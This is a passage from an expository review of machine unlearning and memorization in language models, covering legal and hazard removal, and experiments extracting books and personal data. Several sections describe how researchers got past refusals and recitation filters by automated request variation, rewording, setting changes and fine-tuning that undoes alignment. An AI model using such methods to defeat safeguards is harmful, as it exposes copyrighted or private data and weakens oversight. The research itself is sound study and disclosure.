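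Copyright law has not settled on a yardstick. The storage view of memorized text calls for something like the information yardstick, and the functional view for the cost yardstick. Bogen and colleagues reject a tempting argument that a developer might base on the retraining yardstick, which is that the plaintiff's book did not cause the output because a model trained without it would have produced the same passage. Other copies and adaptations of the book probably remain in the training data, and even two models trained on identical data can give different outputs.

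When the concern is weapons, the main question is whether the model gives a malicious person substantially more help than that person could get elsewhere for the same effort. A biosecurity official has no particular interest in whether the model resembles one that never saw a given virology paper.

### Undoing examples or removing what they stand for

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different jobs. One is to undo the effect of training on the particular examples in the forget set, which they call untraining. The other is to treat those examples as a sample of something larger, such as a concept or a behaviour, and remove all of it. They want to reserve "unlearning" for this larger job, but Yoon and colleagues want to reserve it for almost the same thing as untraining. Because the two proposals conflict, "concept removal" is a safer name for the larger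 job.

Formally, the two problems differ only in which examples are left out of training. Untraining aims for the model $A(D\setminus S)$, trained without the examples someone supplied. Concept removal aims for $A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$, trained without any example of the concept, including those nobody found. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes, where the forget set contains one star and two circles. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises circles because many others remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because stars were rare. After concept removal, it recognises neither shape.

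A method that works well for removing a text can work badly for removing an ability, and vice versa. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed catastrophically when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples. Tests designed for one problem don't work for the other either. A common privacy test is meant to detect whether the forget-set documents were in the training data. A model could pass it for every document on a list of virology papers and still retain virology knowledge from papers not on the list.

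Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for deletion requests and the removal of specified copyrighted sentences, and "concept removal" for the removal of dangerous knowledge and artistic styles. In safety work, the forget set may not come from the model's training data, since researchers often work on models whose training data they have never seen.

### What one document contributes

The memorization score, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work, measures how much one training example affects the model's performance on that same example. For a text, let $x_i$ be the start of a passage and $y_i$ the correct continuation. The score is

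$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first probability is the chance that a model trained on all the data gets the continuation right, and the second is the same chance for a model trained on all the data except that example. The numbers below are invented to show how the score behaves.

| Target | Trained on everything | Without one document | Score | Without every document that teaches it |
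|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage that appears in one place only | 0.90 | almost 0 | 0.90 | almost 0 |
| A textbook fact, tested with four options | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| A famous passage, quoted on many sites | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

Removing the one document that contains the unique passage solves the problem. Perfectly untraining one document that teaches the textbook fact changes almost nothing, because other documents teach it too. Leaving the model unchanged would therefore nearly meet the retraining yardstick, but it wouldn't help the biosecurity official. To reduce the model to guessing, at 0.25, a developer would have to find every document that teaches the fact.

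The famous passage is a text, but its score is similar to the textbook fact's. A novelist who gets her own file deleted gains very little. She is still better off than the official, because a developer can search for quotations by their wording, while a fact may appear in any wording. For an ability, there may be no complete set of documents to find. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that their definition of concept removal does not cover very general abilities, such as how an image model detects edges, which may arise from many different training examples.

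Differential privacy is a way of training that strictly limits how much any one record can affect the model. One person's data has so little effect on a model trained this way that a developer can leave the model unchanged when that data has to be removed. But the same model may still have learned a dangerous subject well from many documents together.

Training on one example can also affect how a model performs on others, which researchers call cross-influence. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove them. The model could refuse every problem in that dataset and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack that improvement, a properly unlearned one must lose it too. So a legal demand to remove identifiable documents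 can also require removing an ability.

### Weights, outputs and uses

Bogen and colleagues list several mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods do. One is that suppression does not replace removal. If a law required a company to remove a record from its training data, the company would probably not comply by just making the record less likely to appear in the model's answers. Suppression may still satisfy a copyright owner, but it is a much poorer substitute for removal when the target is hazardous knowledge in an open-weight model.

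Removal also doesn't guarantee anything about outputs. The image generator that drew Mickey Mouse from people's holiday photographs is one example. Bogen and colleagues give a less obvious one from privacy. A developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of similar people. A user then enters the person's address and a few other details, and the model infers a health condition from patterns in the remaining records. The inference may violate the person's privacy even if it is wrong.

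A developer could respond by removing more, but it is rarely clear where to stop. A request to delete a woman's pictures may or may not cover family photographs, or street scenes in which she walks past. Yoon and colleagues point out that "forget Stephen King" could refer to facts about his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. In American copyright law, the boundary depends on whether two works are "substantially similar", which courts judge case by case and no program can compute. A filter strict enough to catch every infringing depiction of Spiderman would also block lawful parodies.

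A model's outputs are also distinct from the model itself and from what people do with them. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks a model to explain the hard parts. Another user might lack only one harmless detail about a single reaction and ask for that. A tester who read either answer alone might find nothing wrong with it. A recited chapter is easier to judge because a tester can compare it with the book, but a court may still need to know what the user did with it.

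### Is legal compliance the easier case?

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) call privacy and legal compliance the "most viable application" of unlearning, because the developer removes specific, identifiable data points and does not have to control a broad ability. They rank targets by how hard they are to trace to training data. Single documents are the easiest, followed by knowledge spread over many documents, knowledge that is dangerous only if certain people have it, and abilities that arise when a model combines several basic skills.

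Their main worry about removing abilities is that the model may reconstruct them. A model that has lost a particular attack on computer systems may work it out again from ordinary programming knowledge, and one that has lost a method for making a chemical may find another from the chemistry it kept. Removing more knowledge to prevent this creates other problems, since a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to notice them in the code it writes.

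Barez and colleagues argue that reconstruction is possible, but they report no experiment in which a model rebuilt an ability it had truly lost.

 

They cite studies in which further training on harmless text brought hazardous knowledge back, but those studies are better evidence that the knowledge was never removed than that the model rebuilt it. How much a model can rebuild should also depend on what was removed. A model that reasons well may work out a method that follows from textbook principles, but it cannot work out the result of an experiment that nobody could have predicted. Some hazardous material is as easy to identify as a book. Bogen and colleagues give the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example of data that a developer might simply leave out.

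In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran a fairly direct test of the claim that legal data are identifiable. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, and recorded which ones it continued exactly for the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed about 152,000 sequences this way. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

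The sequences survived mostly because the data still contained near-duplicates. For every surviving sequence that Liu and colleagues looked up, they found close variants that the exact search had missed. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, about 1% of the sequences survived, and more of these were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment that deleted only exact copies, using 1,000 memorized sequences and a one-billion-parameter model, and a significant share again remained extractable.

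These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary page of a novel, because the researchers chose sequences that a model had already memorized. Such sequences are more likely than most to be famous quotations or standard wording found all over the web. But copyright owners tend to complain about the texts that models recite. Liu and colleagues also showed that an exact search of the training data proves little. They fine-tuned models on garbled versions of recent texts, for instance with about half the tokens replaced at random. The models learned to complete the originals, so a developer could honestly report that a text was not in the data even though the model recited it.

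Barez and colleagues are therefore right about one kind of legal request, where the data are rare and someone can point to them, such as a phone number on a single web page. Removing a widely quoted book is closer to removing a concept, because the novelist's own file is one sample of what the developer has to find.

### How much failure each purpose can bear

Legal removal may also be harder than hazard removal because it can leave less room for error. A 100,000-word novel can be split into 2,000 passages of 50 words. If, purely for illustration, each passage independently has a 0.1% chance of remaining extractable after unlearning, the chance that at least one remains extractable is about 86%. One long recited passage could be enough for a lawsuit. However, Bogen and colleagues expect that regulators and judges could accept reasonable efforts in place of perfect results.

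Partial removal of a hazardous ability can be worth having. Imagine a task with ten steps, all of which must go right, and a model that gives correct advice on each step 98% of the time. Someone who follows the advice succeeds about 82% of the time. If unlearning lowers the figure per step to 80%, success falls to about 11%, even though the model still knows most of the subject. (These numbers are invented too, and a real attacker could check the advice against other sources.)

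This advantage depends on the attacker having to repeat the work each time. With an open-weight model, one skilled person can restore the ability and publish the result, and everyone else then only has to download it. A single successful attack also does far more harm than a leaked page, so a safety team may reasonably require a stricter passing score than a publisher, even if it uses a more lenient measure.

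Results about texts and personal facts therefore apply unevenly to hazardous knowledge, and apply best to hazardous facts that are specific and hard to guess, because the same tests work on them. Deeb and Roger's test works only on facts that don't help anyone guess one another, and they say it cannot measure the removal of a skill such as coding. Failures should apply more broadly than successes. If a method leaves a sentence recoverable when that sentence appeared in one document, there is little reason to trust it with knowledge that thousands of documents teach. Removing the sentence is an easier test than the one the official needs a method to pass.

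## Extracting books and personal data from models in use

The simplest way to find out whether a model contains a text is to prompt it and see whether the text comes out. Researchers have done this with open-weight models, where they can also read the probabilities behind each answer, and with commercial models, where they see only the answers. As far as outsiders know, the developers either did nothing about the books, trained the models to withhold them, or filtered the output. The results are therefore evidence about suppression and can't show whether unlearning works.

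### The 50-token test

In the standard test, the tester gives the model 50 tokens of text from its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, about 37 words. In the classic version, the model gets one attempt and always picks the most probable next token.

The match has to be long because language is predictable. Any good model will continue "I look forward to hearing" with "from you", whether or not it has memorized a particular letter. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tests this on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. When the target was only 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, but it also completed 1.84% of the later passages. Roughly a quarter of the apparent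 memorization was therefore good guessing. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

Even a long match isn't evidence of memorization if the prompt gave the answer away. A chatbot told to repeat a paragraph will repeat it, whether or not it has memorized the text. A less obvious example is a method researchers devised to search for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. The method worked with Llama 2 13B on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But Cooper and colleagues found that it worked equally well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after Meta had trained the model. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper raises both objections,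 that matches are too short and that prompts give away the answer, against *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models that counted matches of five words.

A long match also doesn't show which file the model learned the text from. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These passages were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, that were probably in Phi 4's training data from other sources.

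### How many attempts a test needs

Because a chatbot's output depends partly on chance, testers need to repeat their prompts. If the model produces a memorized passage with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 1% chance of reproducing a passage on each attempt, a hundred attempts will extract it at least once with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts. An auditor who tries every page of a novel once and extracts nothing therefore has fairly weak evidence that the model can't reproduce the text.

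Even if a model rarely completes a passage, a developer with many users may end up giving it to many people. Cooper and colleagues, in their study of books, imagine a million people each entering the start of a passage that the model completes once in a thousand attempts. About 1,000 of them would receive the passage.

### Books in open-weight models

For the main part of that study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta, among others, used for training. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They applied the 50-token test every ten characters through each book, then calculated how much of the book lay within passages that the model would complete at least once in a thousand attempts.

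The low averages were misleading because memorization varied widely between books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and for most of the 200 books the extractable share was below 2%. But it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. About 43% of the *Harry Potter* book was in passages that the model would complete at least half the time.

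The amount of a book that could be extracted also varied widely between models of similar size. The researchers could extract about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 6% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B. Training choices probably explain much of the difference, because a model memorizes a text more readily when the training data contains many copies of it.

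As a check, the researchers ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the Llama models. They found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

To extract a whole book with 50-token prompts, someone would already need half of the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to extract *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B starting from only the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. They fed the model's output back to it, 50 tokens at a time, and inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter.

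This produced a nearly perfect copy of the 304-page book. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical, and most of the differences were in formatting, such as spacing and capital letters. Beam search is deterministic, so the result is reproducible. The researchers call it an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

### Why a court saw so little

A month after the first version of this study appeared, Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Kadrey v. Meta* that Llama could not produce enough of the plaintiffs' books to matter. The *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) reports that Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the models regurgitate training text and never got more than 50 tokens from those books. The plaintiffs' own expert got 50 tokens in 60% of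 tests with the Llama model most prone to regurgitation, and she testified that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books.

The contrast with *Harry Potter* comes mostly from the choice of books. J. K. Rowling was not among the thirteen plaintiffs, and Cooper and colleagues found that the models had memorized very little of most of the plaintiffs' works. They could extract less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* from any model. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a good deal of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. A lawsuit over other books might have produced a very different record.

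The models may have differed too. Cooper and colleagues tested base versions, which only continue a text, whereas the judge gave weight to the extra training Meta had used to teach its models not to output copyrighted text. The methods certainly differed, because the experts tried to get Llama to output text, while Cooper and colleagues calculated probabilities. Those calculations also reveal passages that would take hundreds of attempts to extract.

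If the plaintiffs' expert got 50 consecutive tokens (about 37 words) that were not in her prompt, most researchers would take that as evidence that Llama had memorized the passage. But Judge Chhabria wanted to know whether anyone could use Llama to read the books instead of buying them, and 37 words are trivial for that purpose.

### Four commercial models

These results did not show what a commercial service would output despite its filters and trained refusals. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such services between mid-August and mid-September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model the first few words of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the answer was close enough to the original, they kept asking the model to go on, without supplying any more of the book.

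Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used a known automated technique that varies a request until one version gets past the model's refusals. They scored the output by counting only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book, a much stricter threshold than the usual 37 words. The table gives the results of Ahmed and colleagues for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

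| Model | Share of book extracted | Longest near-exact stretch | Attempts needed to get past refusals | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The longest exact passage that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 was slightly over 4,000 characters, or perhaps 700 words.

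*Harry Potter* was unusually easy to extract. The researchers tried eleven in-copyright books, and most experiments extracted 10% or less, even though most of the books were chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet they recovered almost all of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, and two that are out of copyright, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. None of the models could adequately continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel. They also failed on a novel published at the end of July 2025, included as a check because the models could hardly have trained on it. Even a small percentage can amount to a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words.

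These figures are not a ranking of the companies, because the researchers adjusted the settings for each model and mostly reported the best single run. They say they can't conclude that Claude memorizes more than the others.

Output filters sometimes interrupted the extraction. After a number of requests, Google's service began returning empty answers with a link to its documentation on recitation. The researchers changed their settings and reworded the request, and the service returned the text again. Changing the settings also stopped Claude's refusals. Several runs then continued for hundreds of requests, each asking for the next part of the same novel. A filter that compared the whole conversation with the book should have detected this easily, so part of the weakness may be that each answer was checked separately.

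If American courts ask how easy a work is to extract, as Lemley and Cooper expect, the Gemini run may be worse for a developer than the Claude run, even though it recovered less of the book. It cost $2.44 and needed nothing to get past an initial refusal, while the Claude run cost about $120 and began with hundreds of attempts to defeat one. (In either case, buying the book is a more sensible way to read it.)

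Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its Claude app, though the researchers do not claim their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

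Newer models have since replaced all four. Their training data, refusals and filters may differ, so the 2025 percentages may not apply to models released in 2026. The results still give reason to doubt a developer's assurance that its safeguards prevent recitation, because these four services had safeguards too.

### Copies with small changes

Exact matching misses slightly altered copies, as the filter experiment by Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a test for exact copies can miss.

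One of Cooper and colleagues' examples is a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, which LLaMA 1 13B would continue word for word 14.3% of the time. The model's most likely continuation was slightly different, so the classic one-attempt test would have recorded a failure. Three nearly identical continuations, including the exact one, had a combined probability of 35.8%. The researchers also found that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages they tested exactly, and 2.57% when they allowed small differences. For some passages, the chance of a near-copy was over 85% even though the chance of an exact copy was zero.

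With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions with at most two tokens changed, so nobody can list all the near-copies in advance. Cooper and colleagues used a form of beam search to find the likely ones, which took about as much computing as 20 attempts per passage. Estimating the same risk by repeated prompting can take 100,000 attempts.

Filtering is easier than this suggests, because a filter can look for short runs of words. If a model changes two words in a 37-word passage, at least twelve consecutive words remain unchanged somewhere in it, and a filter that checks eight-word runs would catch them. Frequent changes are harder to catch. A filter can ignore differences in capitalization and spacing, but it will still miss a paraphrase or a translation.

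A novelist may not much mind if a recitation filter lets a loose paraphrase through, since it is a poor substitute for her book. But a paraphrased protocol for something hazardous is as useful as the original, so the filter gives almost no protection. The developer would need a filter that detects hazardous content however it is worded, and such filters make their own mistakes.

### Phone numbers and email addresses

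A phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens, so tests for personal data need another standard of evidence. Length matters in tests on books because long passages are hard to guess, and a random ten-digit number is hard to guess too. Suppose a model writes 5,000 random ten-digit numbers and a tester compares them with a list of 4,503 real ones. The expected number of chance matches is

$$\frac{5000\times 4503}{10^{10}}\approx 0.002$$

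(Real phone numbers share area codes, which raises the figure, but several matches would still be hard to explain by luck.)

Email addresses are much easier to guess. A model given a person's name and employer in the prompt can often work out the address from the company's usual pattern without having memorized it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) therefore proposes a way to test memorization that controls for such cues.

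*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J-6B, a small open-weight model from 2021, produced real email addresses when given almost no cues. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an email header whose "From", "To" and "Subject" lines were blank. Averaged over three runs, the answers contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of a bankrupt energy company's messages that was in the training data. That is about one distinct address for every 13 prompts.

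They counted only addresses that they could find in the training data, because a model prompted with "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. Even the verified count may include some addresses that GPT-J-6B assembled from a common name and Enron's usual pattern.

How much a leak matters depends on what the person prompting the model already knows. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) tests open models with 3,333 email addresses, 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 web addresses from the Pile, a public collection of training text. It considers one attacker who has some of the original training text and another who knows little more than the victim's name. The second attacker is the more realistic threat to someone who wants their phone number removed from a model, because an attacker who already has the web page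 listing the number doesn't need the model.

*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) examines whether a prompt in one language can extract personal data that a model learned in another. The question matters for filters and refusals that developers have tested mainly in English. The study covers email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles, and warns against applying its leakage rates to identity numbers, financial details or health records. Like the other experiments on personal data described here, it used open-weight models. Its results are therefore better evidence of what models store than of what a commercial chatbot would reveal.

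### What a failed attempt leaves open

A model can fail to recite a passage for reasons other than the passage being absent from its weights. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and refused to continue. Ahmed and colleagues then ran a more intensive test, restarting at the beginning of each chapter and retrying after refusals. This extracted more text from the books, so at least some of the text that had seemed to be missing was stored but withheld.

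Longer prompts can also extract much more of a book. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Models memorize some text that ordinary prompting would practically never produce. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with a book he published after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. The model cannot have memorized the later book, so the highest probability it gave to any 50-token passage there measures how well it can guess text it has not memorized. After excluding quotations from older works, they put this probability at $10^{-21}$, or one in a billion trillion.

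About 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* was in passages to which the model gave a probability above this threshold, which suggests that it had memorized them. Only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model was likely to reproduce exactly within 100,000 attempts each. At a thousand prompts a second, extracting a passage right at the threshold would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The threshold is based on a single comparison book, so the evidence of memorization is weak for passages just above it. But 55.6% of the novel still passed when the researchers made the threshold 100,000 times stricter.

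Memorized text that no one can extract by prompting may not matter much to a copyright owner. It matters more to a developer that applies an unlearning method and then reports that the model no longer recites the book. A prompting test would have missed most of what Llama 3.1 70B had memorized of *The Da Vinci Code*, even though nobody had tried to remove it. People who have a model's weights can also do more than prompt it.

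The same problem affects prompting tests for hazardous knowledge, where testers usually have no exact text to look for. They can compare a virus's genetic sequence with a known one, as they would a page of a novel, but they need an expert to check advice on a laboratory method. Even if the advice is correct, the model may have worked it out rather than memorized it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 recited novels easily, but this is also weak evidence about how they would handle questions on weapons, because their developers may have trained them much harder to refuse those.

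## Fine-tuning models that were trained to withhold text

A chatbot that does not recite a novel may still have the text in its weights. A tester can check by training the chatbot further on other material and then asking for the novel again. If the chatbot now recites a long passage word for word, that passage must have been in its weights already.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports recovering thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models by undoing their alignment, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Cooper, who worked on the study, says the team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to weaken ChatGPT's alignment, then got it to produce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.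 They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, the usual standard in tests on books.

An older attack by the same group needed only a prompt. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the prompt bypassed the model's alignment and made it revert to data from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. A company can block a specific prompt once it knows about it, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights and so affects every answer it gives afterwards.

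### From plot summaries to novels

In March 2026, Xinyue Liu and three coauthors released *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 whole books in four steps.

1. They split each book into excerpts of roughly 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one in about half its length, keeping the order of events.
2. They fine-tuned each model to turn summaries like these back into the original prose, using other books and never the one they meant to test.
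3. They gave the fine-tuned model the summaries of the test book, along with the author's name and a word count, and collected 100 answers to each.
4. They searched the answers for runs of words that also appeared in the book.

For 30 of the books, the researchers fine-tuned the models on other work by the same author, using between 329 and 5,736 examples. For the remaining 51 books, by 32 authors, they fine-tuned only on books by Haruki Murakami. They fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, Gemini through Google's, and DeepSeek, an open-weight model, through an outside service.

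The main measure is coverage:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{words of the book that fall inside at least one match}}{\text{all words of the book}}$$

A match is any run of five or more words that an answer shares with the book, after the researchers remove runs of five or more words that also appear in the prompt.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage, and the longest passage it reproduced from any of the 81 books was 26 words. It did not refuse the requests. When given a summary of an early scene in Sally Rooney's *Normal People*, for example, it followed the plot but wrote its own ornate prose.

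After fine-tuning, the three models' coverage averaged 35% on books by the author they had trained on. After training on Murakami, it averaged 49% on books by other authors. Coverage reached 85% or more in only three of the 243 book-model combinations, for *Coraline*, *Twilight* and *Sapiens*. The longest passage in a single answer was 467 words, from *The Hunger Games*. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o after training on Murakami.

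| Test book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest passage in one answer | Passages of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 8% | 92% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10% | 79% | 467 words | 485 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6% | 72% | 425 words | 551 |
| *Homo Deus* | 7% | 47% | 102 words | 263 |
| *The Client* | 8% | 47% | 20 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6% | 25% | 15 words | 0 |

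Fine-tuning a model on Murakami's work probably does not extract more of other authors' novels than fine-tuning it on those authors' own work. The amount of text extracted depended mostly on the test book. The 51 books in the Murakami test include many bestsellers, and coverage was higher for books with more ratings on Goodreads (a correlation of 0.70). When the researchers replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors, coverage changed by only about 3 points on average.

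### Public-domain novels and machine-written stories

The researchers also varied the fine-tuning text, this time testing only on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories credited to an invented author worked much less well, raising GPT-4o's coverage to 19%, compared with 72% after Murakami. Its longest passage stayed at 18 words.

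*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* attributes the difference to the models' pretraining data. Woolf's novels are almost certainly in that data and the synthetic stories are not, so on this account training on Woolf reconnects a model to text it has stored. Cooper suggests that real literary prose may instead teach a model to turn a detailed summary into book-like wording. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. But even after training on the synthetic stories, Gemini produced a memorized passage of 64 words and DeepSeek one of 90, both much too long to be chance matches.

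The Woolf result is a problem for companies that sell fine-tuning. They might screen customers' uploads for copyrighted books, but they would have no copyright reason to reject *Mrs Dalloway*. An output filter can still help. Gemini often returned an empty answer with a notice of recitation, sometimes naming the book, and this lowered some of its scores. But the filter missed some text, including a 445-word passage that Gemini produced from *Sapiens*.

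### One model at three stages

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4o would have recited *Coraline* before its assistant training, because OpenAI has not released that earlier version. Meta did release Llama 3.1 405B both as a base model and in a version with instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* uses this model to compare three stages:

| Stage of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
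|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| After instruction training | 10.5–24.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 49.7–80.3% |

This is the study's clearest test of whether training a model to be an assistant removes memorized text or hides it. The base model produced the text, mostly stopped producing it after instruction training, and produced it again after training on something else, so instruction training had hidden at least part of it.

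The amount of text recovered is less certain. The 92.0% appears to be a top score, not an average, so the gap between it and 80.3% does not measure how much text instruction training destroyed. All three rows also rely on five-word matches, so some of the rise in the last row could come from the model learning to write more like a novelist, as some of GPT-4o's rise after fine-tuning on synthetic stories probably did.

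### Cooper's objections

Cooper published a critique in September 2026, after actual and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the study in copyright suits. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) places the study among efforts to supply the evidence of market harm that Judge Chhabria found lacking in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Cooper objects to the study's coverage figures and the legal claims that rest on them, but accepts that the longest passages are genuine and thinks it "very plausible" that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorization.

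The matches are too short, in Cooper's view. An invented example is "two cups on the table", which a model could write without having memorized anything. The usual minimum is about 37 words. Pooling the matches makes the problem worse. A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 answers, or about 100 times as much text as the book, and a phrase that turns up once counts everywhere it occurs in the book. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of hitting on a particular five-word phrase by luck in any one answer. The chance that it does so at least once in 100 answers is

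$$1-0.995^{100}\approx 39\%$$

Repeated attempts are useful for finding long passages that a model rarely produces. With five-word matches, they also pile up coincidences.

The table of GPT-4o results shows how little the coverage figure can mean. GPT-4o scored 47% on both Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* and John Grisham's *The Client*, but it produced 263 passages of more than 20 words from the first book and none from the second. Cooper counts 24 of the 243 results in which coverage was between 20% and 51% without a single passage of that length. (The count of long passages compares each answer only with the excerpt that its prompt summarized, so it can miss some from elsewhere in the book.)

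Cooper next objects that the prompts may supply the book's wording. In another invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam, and a decision to go down to the marsh late at night. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which happens to be in the book. The summary contained nearly all of these words, but not five in a row, so the researchers' trimming removes nothing and all eight words count as memorized. Cooper also found that the study's released code instructed GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail. The paper does not mention these instructions, and the code for the other two models does not seem to include them.

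The researchers did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. Any coverage of those books would be a false positive, so this control could have shown how much these problems matter. They described the result with synthetic stories as near-zero extraction, but Cooper points out that 19% cannot be near zero there if it also counts as memorization of a fifth of a book elsewhere.

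The last objection concerns cost, which the study did not report. Cooper estimates that generating the answers cost $11,500 to $14,400 for GPT-4o alone, or roughly $140 to $180 per book, plus about $300 for fine-tuning. The user gets fragments that are mixed with invented prose and possibly out of order, and needs a copy of the book both to write the summaries and to sort the fragments. By contrast, Ahmed and colleagues spent $120 on *Harry Potter* and got nearly the whole book in order.

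The cost of producing such outputs is a strong objection to the study's suggestion that they could replace the books in the market. It would also matter to a court deciding whether a work is easy to extract. But it is irrelevant to whether the text is still in the weights, and a single 400-word passage in the output is enough to show that it is.

### What the revised version adds

The researchers' revision of 6 November 2026 includes two controls for chance matches. They compared 30 books with unrelated books and found average coverage of 0.9%. They also compared the same 30 books with answers that the fine-tuned models had written for other books and found an average of 11.1%. The main results of 35% and 49% are well above both figures, so chance matches explain only part of them.

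The second control also gives a rough idea of the coverage to expect when there is nothing to find. The lowest score for Llama 3.1 405B after instruction training was 10.5%. A tester who saw only that score could reasonably have concluded that the model did not know the book.

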